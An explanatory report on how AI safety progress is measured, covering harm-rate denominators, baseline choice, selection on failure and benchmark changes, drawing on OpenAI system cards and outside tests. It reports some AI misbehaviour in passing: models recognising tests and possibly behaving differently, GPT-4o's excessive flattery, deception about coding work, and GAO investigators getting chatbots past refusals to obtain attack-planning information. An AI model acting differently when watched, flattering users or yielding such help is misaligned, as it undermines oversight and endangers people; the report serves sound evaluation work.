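# Measuring progress in AI safety when benchmarks and user populations change over time

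## What does it mean for an AI system to become less harmful?

At its simplest, progress in AI safety means that newer AI systems do less harm than older ones, whether directly or by helping people cause it. Most of the evidence comes as percentages. A developer reports that a new model gives harmful answers less often than the last one, or an outside tester puts the same questions to several generations of models and reports a trend. Developers publish many of these figures in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its testing and safeguards. They publish others in announcements. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that undesired responses to users in mental distress fell by 65 to 80%.

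AI systems can cause many kinds of harm. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT, from harassment and sexual content to deceiving the user about the model's use of tools. A more capable model is not necessarily less harmful. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, observe that OpenAI's GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2 but may still count as less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

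### Harm rates and their denominators

A harm rate is the share of examined responses, conversations or users for which someone has recorded a harmful outcome. The choice of denominator matters because the three rates can move in different directions. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, who hold 50,000 conversations in each of two weeks, but the conversations are twice as long in the second week. The share of responses with a harmful outcome could fall while the share of conversations with one rises.

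| Harm rate | First week | Second week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 100 of 500,000 (0.020%) | 120 of 1,000,000 (0.012%) | down 40% |
| Per conversation | 50 of 50,000 (0.10%) | 60 of 50,000 (0.12%) | up 20% |
| Per user per week | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | doubled |

Twice as many people have received a harmful response. The developer could still truthfully announce a 40% fall in the share of responses that are harmful, because most of the extra messages were harmless.

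OpenAI's October 2025 estimates measure both the share of weekly active users and the share of messages. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT for 0.15% of users and in 0.03% of messages. The share of users is larger in each case because one message in a week is enough to count a person, and most of that person's other messages may concern something else. The ratio of the two suicide figures is not useful because only the message figure includes implicit indicators.

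These are estimates of prevalence, or how common something is in production traffic (the conversations real users have with a released system). They measure distress among users, not the rate of harm, because ChatGPT may have answered any given one of those people well or badly. Prevalence could rise because worse answers deepen people's distress, or equally because more people in distress turn to a chatbot. Calculating a harm rate also requires knowing how often the model fails in such conversations.

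### Tests before release and estimates from real use

Before release, developers mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and a grader (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each response counts as harmful. Many safety tests use a challenge set of prompts that earlier models answered badly, because recent models fail so rarely on ordinary prompts that nearly all of them would score close to the maximum. A benchmark of ordinary prompts would then be saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the models.

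A failure rate measured on hard prompts does not show how often a system fails in everyday use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average production traffic, so the result does not mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of the conversations in which a user mentions suicide. Such misreadings are easy to make because most benchmarks produce a number that looks like a probability. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or solely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. The reviewers recommend calling this proportion an observed frequency, and they calculate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ in risk by an order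 of magnitude once one allows for how often the dangerous situation arises in use. Similarly, halving a score on a toxicity scale need not halve anyone's exposure to harm, since few researchers have checked what a point on the scale corresponds to outside the test.

A test lets researchers control the conditions. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which 157 simulated users in mental health crises talked with 77 variants of AI models. Because the researchers can reuse each simulated user's profile, they can compare an old model with a new one under nearly the same conditions, without involving real people in crisis. Such a comparison is impossible with real conversations, because no two are the same.

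A controlled comparison does not guarantee that the result will carry over to real use. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's challenge sets with what happened after release. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the challenge set for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but disallowed sexual content in production traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses. This was one of the worse cases, but the challenge sets correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in only 16 of 27 comparisons, which covered nine kinds of content and three successive releases. Part of the reason may be evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests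 and about 5% of those from production.

Estimates from production traffic show how often something happens in ordinary use, which a challenge set cannot. But they require a model to be in use already, so any harm they reveal has already reached people. They also cover only the traffic the developer is able and willing to examine. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API use. A harm concentrated in the excluded traffic would not show up. Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the secrecy of the large companies for much of what the public and clinicians still do not know.

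### What goes into a measured rate

A harm rate depends on the model, but also on the safeguards around it, the prompts or conversations in the sample, the grader, the definition of harm and the people using the system.

Safeguards are the easiest of these to overlook. The same model may run with filters and crisis banners in a consumer app and without them through a programming interface. Transluce could test some older models only through the interface, because the developers had withdrawn them from their apps, and it cautions that the versions consumers used may have behaved differently. Results can also depend on whether the safeguards were active during the test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes a dispute about this over the teenage version of ChatGPT. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that it often alerted parents late or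 not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the safeguards can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked to a parent for long enough and still produced no timely alerts.

The definition of harm determines which responses count toward a system's harm rate. OpenAI's reductions refer to responses that "do not fully comply" with its guidelines, a wider class than responses that injure someone. Most benchmarks also count mild and severe failures equally. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity.

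In a hypothetical example, a developer samples a million conversations and finds a harmful response in 800 of them, a harm rate of 0.08%. All 800 are among the 10,000 conversations that touch on self-harm, so the model mishandles 8% of those. A year later, the developer samples another million conversations and reports a harm rate of 0.04%. Any of the following could explain the drop.

| What changed | How the reported rate halves | Conversations in which a harmful response reaches the user, per million |
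|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model mishandles 4% of self-harm conversations | 400 |
| Safeguards | The model is the same, and a new filter blocks half of its harmful responses | 400 |
| Sample | The developer stops sampling a kind of conversation that held half of the failures | 800 |
| Grader | A new grader overlooks half of the harmful responses | 800 |
| Definition | Leaving out a helpline number no longer counts as harmful, and that was half of the cases | 800 by the old definition |
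| Users | New users arrive with office work, and self-harm comes up in 5,000 conversations per million | 400 |

Most readers of the headline would assume the first row applies. The filter in the second row also protects people, as long as they reach the model through a product that has it. In the next three rows, nobody is any safer. In the last row, the rate really has halved, but a person who brings up self-harm faces the same 8% risk as before. If the newcomers have doubled the total traffic, the number of mishandled conversations is also unchanged.

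### Relative changes, absolute changes and counts

The fall from 0.08% to 0.04% is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 0.04 percentage points, or 4 conversations in every 10,000. A fall from 8% to 4% on a challenge set is also a relative reduction of 50%, but the absolute reduction is 400 in every 10,000. A relative reduction alone therefore does not show the size of the problem.

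Relative changes are especially erratic when the starting rate is tiny. In the production data of Williams and colleagues, extremist content rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, while harassment rose only a little more than twofold, from 32.0 to 70.4. But harassment accounted for some 38 additional bad responses per 100,000, and extremism for about two. Which change is worse depends on how much more serious one considers extremist content, and neither the relative nor the absolute figures measure that.

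The number of people affected also depends on how many users there are, not just on the rate. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gave OpenAI's estimate as 1.2 million people a week, which is 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users that the company's chief executive had announced that month. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million. The count rose by 150,000 because the user base had grown, with no new measurement of the rate. The two articles therefore don't show whether distress among ChatGPT's users had become more or less common.

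The rate can also fall while the count stays the same. Suppose the share fell to 0.10% while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users. The rate would have dropped by a third, but the number of users would have grown by half, so the count would still be 1.2 million. The rate is the better guide to the average user's situation, but a crisis line deciding how many staff to hire needs the count.

### Why rare events need large samples

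Most of the production rates above are well under one in a thousand. A small test will probably miss failures that rare, so finding none is weak evidence that they don't occur. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for samples larger than 30.

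A thousand responses without a failure are thus compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%, more than three times the rate of disallowed sexual content that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. At that measured rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain no cases about 41% of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 0.04% takes 7,500 trials without a failure. Distinguishing a rate of 0.04% from one of 0.08% takes about 59,000 conversations from each period, by the usual formula with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the use in question and that the grader misses nothing, which is a strong assumption when failures are so rare.

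Harm from language models is also hard to measure because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, 74.0% drew at least one. Most benchmarks take only one or a few answers per prompt, so they can miss a failure even when they include the prompt that triggers it.

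Such failures still occur at the scale of a popular chatbot. Angell and colleagues calculate that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query will occur about once a day on average in a system that receives a million queries a day. Williams and colleagues concede that their method, applied to a million conversations, would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this would not help with failures that arise only from abilities never used in the older conversations.

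## How does the choice of baseline change the size of an improvement?

If an earlier model fails at a rate *a* and a newer one at a rate *b*, the percentage reduction in failures is 1 − *b*/*a*. The earlier model is the baseline, and a developer can usually choose from several, such as the version people were using last week or a notorious model from the year before. The developer also chooses the prompts for the comparison, and a bad choice can make one of two equally safe models look much safer than the other.

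### Three measures of one update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its announcement later that month covered psychosis and mania (labeled "mental health"), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each category, OpenAI estimated how responses changed in production traffic, had clinicians rate responses, and scored the old and new models on a challenge set. The headline range of 65 to 80% comes only from the production estimates.

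| | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 |
| Conversations | Recent real conversations | Difficult conversations | More than 1,000 per category, chosen as likely to draw a bad response |
| Grader | Not named; applies OpenAI's guidelines | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Automated |
| Mental health | 65% fewer undesired responses | 39% fewer (677 responses) | 27% to 92% compliant; failures down 89% |
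| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 responses) | 77% to 91% compliant; failures down 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 responses) | 50% to 97% compliant; failures down 94% |

In the mental health category, the same update reduced failures by 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the comparison. All three figures can be correct. The 39% comes from clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The other two figures use the August GPT-5 as the baseline. Compliance on the challenge set rose by 65 percentage points and failures in production fell by 65%, but the matching numbers are a coincidence.

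Combining the columns does not give a reliable comparison of the August GPT-5 with GPT-4o, because the result depends on whether the October and August models are compared on production traffic or on the challenge set. On mental health, the October model had 0.61 times the failures of GPT-4o by the clinicians' count and 0.35 times those of the August model in production. Dividing 0.61 by 0.35 suggests that the August model failed 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o. The same calculation with the challenge set in place of production traffic gives 5.6 times. For emotional reliance, the two results are 2.9 and 9.7 times.

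The division would be valid only if the same graders had judged all three models on the same prompts. An update may fix most of the moderately difficult conversations but few of the hardest, so its percentage reduction can depend on how many of each the sample contains. The graders also differ. Even the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of responses, and there is no reason to expect an automated grader to apply the same standard as they did.

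OpenAI attributes the 65% improvement in production for self-harm to both the new model and "additional safeguards" introduced over the same period. Its announcement mentions several product changes, including wider access to crisis hotlines and the rerouting of sensitive conversations to safer models. The challenge set measures the model's own responses, whereas part of the improvement in production may come from these other changes.

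OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind the production and clinician percentages, so the absolute reductions are unknown. The clinicians' figures are also imprecise. Suppose the 677 mental health responses came in equal numbers from the two models, and 40% of GPT-4o's responses failed. The 95% confidence interval around the 39% reduction would then run from about 23% to 51%, so the differences between the clinicians' three categories may be due to chance.

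### Better than one predecessor, worse than another

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an outside non-profit, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o directly by giving both models the same 120 prompts, including requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 52 of them (43%) and GPT-5 to 63 (53%). According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH's explanation is that GPT-5's "safe-completion" approach, where the model looks for a safe way to answer, prevents harm less well than the outright refusals of earlier models.

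OpenAI replied that CCDH had missed the early October update, along with parental controls and the automatic switch to safer models. It also said that CCDH had accessed GPT-5 through the API, without the ChatGPT app's extra guardrails. Neither point contradicts the finding that the earlier GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o under the test conditions. The missing guardrails give good reason to doubt that 53% is the rate in the app, but they would explain the gap between the models only if the app's guardrails helped GPT-5 more than they helped GPT-4o.

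The gap is uncertain because 120 prompts is a small sample. If CCDH had used a separate random set of prompts for each model, a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. CCDH gave both models the same prompts, which makes the test more sensitive, but how much more depends on how many prompts produced different results for the two models. If about 25 or fewer did, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

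CCDH's result is compatible with OpenAI's announcement because the two concern different versions of GPT-5. In CCDH's test, GPT-5 gave 1.21 times as many harmful answers as GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that the October model had 0.35 times as many self-harm failures as the August model. Multiplying these ratios gives 0.42, or 58% fewer failures than GPT-4o, which is not far from the clinicians' 52%. This match should carry little weight, because the same method produced contradictory answers above, and CCDH and OpenAI used different prompts, definitions of harm and means of access. But the calculation shows how a model could be worse than its predecessor in August and better in October, with both organizations reporting accurately.

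The choice of baseline can determine whether an update looks like an improvement or a decline. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The news site Infobae, citing OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, on the same measures.

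The addendum presents the error rates in a chart without stating the numbers, so suppose that the August model made errors in 10% of answers, the 7 October version in 6% and the update in 7%. OpenAI could then report a 30% reduction since August, and a critic could report a 17% increase since 7 October. The 7 October version is the better baseline for judging the update, because users would otherwise have kept it. Someone who wants to know whether free chatbots became more accurate over the autumn should compare the update with the August model.

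The update also scored lower on health questions than the 7 October version. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder version it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. The score on MentalHealthBench, a similar test about mental health, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Infobae reports a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score was about as uncertain, the drop is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, which would be fairly unlikely by chance.

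Some published comparisons do not name the baseline. Digital Trends reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for "an earlier model". That is a reduction in failures of about 93%, but without knowing which model was the baseline, a reader cannot tell whether it took three months or two years. The percentage is also sensitive to rounding, because so few failures remain. If "roughly 99%" covers anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, the reduction is between 89% and 96%. In the same article, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, by more than two-thirds from GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too flattering, so a large reduction from GPT-4o is comparatively easy to achieve.

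The baseline may be unclear even when the model is named, since many models now run at several levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI wrote in the system card for its August 2026 models that it runs all its safety tests at the lowest settings available to users, because most use happens there. But Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the GPT-6 models for deception about coding work at maximum effort. If extra reasoning changes how well a model behaves, comparing an old model at one setting with a new model at another would mix the effect of the setting with the effect of the new model.

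### Selection on failure

Even with a well-chosen earlier model, the prompts may favour the newer one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the October announcement, states that OpenAI built its challenge sets around cases that its existing models were not yet answering well. A model will do worse on a test built from its own failures than an equally safe rival will. This effect, called selection on failure, is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of anything picked for an extreme result to fall closer to average when measured again.

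Suppose an old model and a new model are equally safe. For each model, 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard. Each fails on 2% of its easy prompts and 40% of its hard ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. A prompt that is hard for the old model is no more likely than any other to be hard for the new one.

A tester gives the old model 1,000 prompts, once each, and keeps the ones it fails. On average there will be 58 of these, 40 from the 100 hard prompts and 18 from the 900 easy ones. Hard prompts were a tenth of the original collection and are now 69% of the challenge set. When the tester runs the old model again on these 58 prompts, it fails 28.2% of the time:

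(40 × 40% + 18 × 2%) / 58 = 28.2%

The new model fails on 5.8% of these prompts, the same rate as on any others. The failure rate appears to have fallen by 79%, but a user who switched from the old model to the new one would be no safer.

Without the rerun, the result would be even more misleading. The old model failed all 58 prompts the first time, so just asking it again would appear to remove 72% of its failures. OpenAI avoided this error by retrospectively running the August model on its new test sets. A rerun still leaves some bias, because the set contains too many prompts that are hard for the old model in particular. Keeping only prompts that the old model failed three times in a row increases this bias, because nearly all of them are hard for it. The old model then fails 40% of the time on a further run, and the apparent improvement grows to 85%.

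The bias can also work against the new model. If the tester collected the new model's failures instead, the old model would fail on 5.8% of them and the new one on 28.2%. Comparing the same two models would then seem to show that safety had become almost five times worse.

The size of the bias depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap. In the table below, both models still fail 5.8% of the time overall.

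| Share of the old model's hard prompts that are also hard for the new model | Old model's failure rate on the challenge set | New model's failure rate | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated weaknesses) | 28.2% | 5.8% | 79% |
| 50% | 28.2% | 15.8% | 44% |
| 80% | 28.2% | 23.2% | 18% |
| 100% (identical weaknesses) | 28.2% | 28.2% | None |

More generally, let *p* be the old model's chance of failing a given prompt, *q* the new model's chance, and E the average over the original collection. If both models are run on the prompts that the old model failed once, the old model's expected failure rate is E[*p*²]/E[*p*], and the new model's is E[*pq*]/E[*p*]. If *p* and *q* are equal on every prompt, the two rates are also equal, and selection creates no false improvement. If *p* and *q* are uncorrelated, the new model's rate is E[*q*], its average over the original collection.

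Selection can also exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose the new model in the example fails half as often as the old one: on 1% of its easy prompts and 20% of its hard ones, or 2.9% overall. If the two models' weaknesses are unrelated, the failure rate on the challenge set would fall from 28.2% to 2.9%, so a true reduction of 50% would appear as one of 90%.

The August and October versions of GPT-5 are closely related and probably share many weaknesses, so the bias in OpenAI's comparison should be smaller than in this example. OpenAI also drew on the failures of its "existing models", in the plural, and a prompt that several models answer badly is more likely to be difficult for any model. But developers use known failures to decide what to fix. If the October version's training concentrated on cases like those in the challenge sets, it could have improved more on them than on equally serious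 cases that nobody had noticed.

The addendum gives some evidence on how much this matters. OpenAI reports results on 13 sets of prompts about disallowed content, and says it built all of them to be challenging. The sets for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August model came out, and OpenAI marks none of the other 11 as new. Failures of the August model, or of very similar models, therefore probably shaped the two new sets more than the others.

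| Set of prompts | Failure rate, August model | Failure rate, October model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | down 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | down 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | down 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | down 44% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 21.5% | 9.0% | down 58% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | down 15% |
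| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | up 12% |

Failures fell far more on the new sets than on any of the older ones, where the median reduction was 26%. Part of the difference must be because the update targeted mental health and emotional reliance rather than, say, harassment. But it also targeted self-harm, and failures on the older self-harm sets fell by less than half. Selection on failure would produce this pattern. It could also be that OpenAI had been working on self-harm for longer and had already fixed the easier problems. We can't separate the two explanations using the addendum's figures.

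Selecting cases where the August model failed is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. OpenAI's production estimates, 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, come from recent conversations, and OpenAI does not say it chose those conversations because the August model had failed on them. The clinicians also preferred the new model when comparing it with a different baseline. The production estimates are probably the better guide to what users gained, though they too come only from OpenAI, and the conversations may have changed between the two periods.

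After the update, the model made something up on 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, up from 49% before. OpenAI had no particular reason to mention this in an announcement about safety in sensitive conversations. But the 65 to 80% figure covers only the areas that OpenAI set out to improve, so it doesn't measure how much safer ChatGPT became overall.

### Why developers test on hard cases anyway

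Developers have a good reason to use difficult prompts despite the bias. Relevant messages are so rare that, by OpenAI's estimates, finding 1,000 of them in a random sample would take about 2 million messages for suicide and 10 million for psychosis and mania. The model would also answer most of them well. OpenAI argues that concentrating on hard cases shows where the model still needs work and measures progress more precisely. With 1,000 conversations, the rise in self-harm compliance from 77% to 91% is almost nine times its standard error, so sampling error is not a serious worry.

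A larger challenge set would measure the misleading 79% from the example more precisely, but it would not remove the bias, which comes from how the tester selects the prompts. To avoid it, a tester can choose hard cases by subject or by the severity of the situation, without first looking at how either model answers. The tester can also use the failures of a third model, provided that it doesn't resemble one of the two models much more than the other. Once both models exist, another option is to draw half of the prompts from each model's failures. In the example, both models would then fail 17% of the time on the combined set, correctly showing no difference.

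Reports often omit which model produced the failures used to build a test. OpenAI's test of factual accuracy for GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, uses real conversations in which users had flagged an error. Help Net Security reports that Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. If the predecessor made the flagged errors, it was at a disadvantage because the prompts were chosen from its own failures. The comparison is much fairer if the errors came from an even older model, since neither Sol's nor its predecessor's failures then determined the prompts.

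The same doubt may apply to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the versions of 7 October, has a section on cases flagged by users. If Luna's factual measures come from such cases, selection could have inflated its lead over the August model. Selection would have less effect on the comparison between the two October versions, if neither produced the flagged answers.

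### OpenAI's replay of a government test

A dispute over a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, involves a similar problem. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to see whether they would help plan an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four supplied usable information, although each also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. By the time GAO published its findings in November, all four developers said their products had improved.

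OpenAI supported its claim by rerunning the investigators' requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the rerun covered the requests behind 325 responses and generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and FedScoop reports that Astra refused the prompts behind all three.

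OpenAI chose those three prompts because the older model answered them badly, which makes them a clear case of selection on failure. In the worked example, the old model fails 28.2% of the time when retested on prompts it has already failed, so it would pass all three on a second attempt about 37% of the time. An equally unsafe new model with unrelated weaknesses would pass all three about 84% of the time. These rates are invented, and the older ChatGPT may have failed the three prompts far more consistently. But even without selection, three passes out of three are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

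The replay of all 325 is better evidence because it includes requests that the older model had handled well. Running the older ChatGPT again on the same requests would show how much the answers vary without any change of model. However, the investigators wrote their requests while talking to the older ChatGPT and could try something else when it refused, so a replay repeats an approach adapted to that model. Investigators talking to Astra would have responded to Astra's refusals instead, and might have found other requests that worked.

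OpenAI and GAO also measured different things. OpenAI counted individual responses that fell short of its policies, while GAO asked whether an investigator could end up with a workable plan. An investigator could get such a plan from many acceptable responses and a few bad ones. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that when OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's many refusals and safer answers, GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

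OpenAI's result therefore suggests that Astra handles this set of requests better, though IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified it. Showing that Astra is harder to misuse would take a new test with many more attempts than GAO made, in which investigators spend the same amount of time on both models, ideally without knowing which is which. GAO agreed that its test had too few trials for statistical significance, and it tried only one of its two attack scenarios on each chatbot.

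## What happens to a trend when the test is revised or replaced?

A safety trend that covers more than a year or two usually includes a change of test. Testers replace a test when models have saturated it, some of its items turn out to be faulty, its questions may have leaked into training data, or the world it describes has changed. The new test is often better, but its scores don't measure the same thing as the old scores, so a trend can jump or drop at the changeover even if the models stay the same.

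### Ceilings and harder successors

OpenAI gave four models both its "Standard" set of requests for disallowed content and a harder successor, the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes these results for requests about violent wrongdoing:

| Model | Failure rate, Standard set | Failure rate, Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 36.7% |
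| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 18.3% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 15.5% |

All four models look equally safe on the Standard set, but on the harder set o4-mini fails 58% less often than GPT-4o, an older model. Someone who had only GPT-4o's Standard score and o4-mini's score on the harder set would see the failure rate rise from zero to 15.5% and wrongly conclude that the newer model was much worse.

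Models may still differ slightly on a saturated test, but detecting the difference takes a large sample when failures are rare. By the formula above, distinguishing a failure rate of 40% from 20% takes about 80 prompts per model, while distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700.

Few safety tests are that large. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), o4-mini scored 0.93 on extremist propaganda in the Standard set, while o3 and the older o1 scored 1. The category had only 30 prompts, and o4-mini failed two of them. If two equally safe models produced two failures between them, both failures would come from the same model about half the time.

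The same system card includes a "Challenging" set, on which o3 and o4-mini scored higher than o1 for requests for self-harm instructions (1 versus 0.85) but lower for threatening hate speech (0.82 versus 0.91). On the Standard set, all three models scored at least 0.99 in both categories, so neither the improvement nor the decline was visible.

### Faulty and leaked items

Faulty test items can make a new model look worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the failure rate on prompts about hate was 5.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that GPT-5.5's high failure rate was caused by requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Removing those requests would lower the failure rate without changing the model. Developers have more reason to investigate a surprisingly bad result than a surprisingly good one, so faults that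 favour a new model may go unnoticed for longer.

Sometimes a developer withdraws a whole test. OpenAI measures how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two of these tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI examined samples by hand, suspected that mismatched grading explained much of the decline, and said it would drop both tests until it had better versions. This is reasonable if the grading was faulty. However, dropping the tests on which a model did worst also raises its average, so averages from before and after the change are not comparable.

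Leakage means that a model has trained on the test items or close copies of them, so a high score may reflect memory. GPT-5.4's system card reports two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI notes that both tests come from the same data as the model's training and don't show how it would handle new attacks. An older model that had not trained on this data would be at a disadvantage, so comparing the two models could overstate progress. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI followed outside reviewers' advice to add an uncontaminated test of laboratory troubleshooting and update an obsolete virology test.

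### OpenAI's changing safety tests

By August 2025, OpenAI was moving from the Standard set to the Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with its ChatGPT agent. The new prompts are mostly long conversations that resemble real use. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the Standard set as "relatively saturated" and announces that OpenAI will soon stop publishing it.

A model's score can change from one report to the next even when the model and the test keep the same names. On threatening hate speech in the Production Benchmarks, o4-mini scored 0.795 in the gpt-oss card and 0.724 in the GPT-5 card, published in the same month, so its failure rate was about a third higher in the second card. On StrongReject, a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), o3 scored 0.97 in April 2025. That August it scored between 0.985 and 0.995 in all four categories,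 so its failure rate fell from about 3% to 1.5% or less. OpenAI may have updated o3, changed the test or changed the grader, and the cards do not give enough detail to tell which.

Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance to its tests. A simulated user reacts to each answer, so the conversations can reveal problems that develop over a long exchange. OpenAI had previously judged only the final response in a conversation, but in the simulations it judges every response and reports the share that complies with its policies.

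Suppose a model gives ten answers in each of 100 conversations and fails only on the last answer in 20 of them. Judging only final answers gives a failure rate of 20%, while judging every answer gives 20 failures out of 1,000, or 2%. Switching from the first method to the second would make the failure rate appear to fall by 90%, only because the denominator grew from 100 to 1,000.

OpenAI replaced its StrongReject-based test before the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In August 2025, GPT-5's thinking model had already withstood at least 99.5% of the attacks in each category, which left little room for scores to rise. In the replacement, attackers adapt and escalate over several turns. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better on the new test than GPT-5.1 Thinking, with a smaller gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

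The replacement also reports a worst-case success rate for the defending model, which falls as attackers make more attempts. A model that withstands 99% of independent attacks would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time. Plotting the two figures on one graph would therefore make safety appear to collapse. By August 2026 OpenAI was still revising the test and described the results as "directional rather than definitive".

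### Which comparisons remain valid

Earlier system cards warned only that the scores of older models might differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) says that scores from previous system cards should generally not be compared directly with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change over time. It makes an exception for the earlier models in its own results table.

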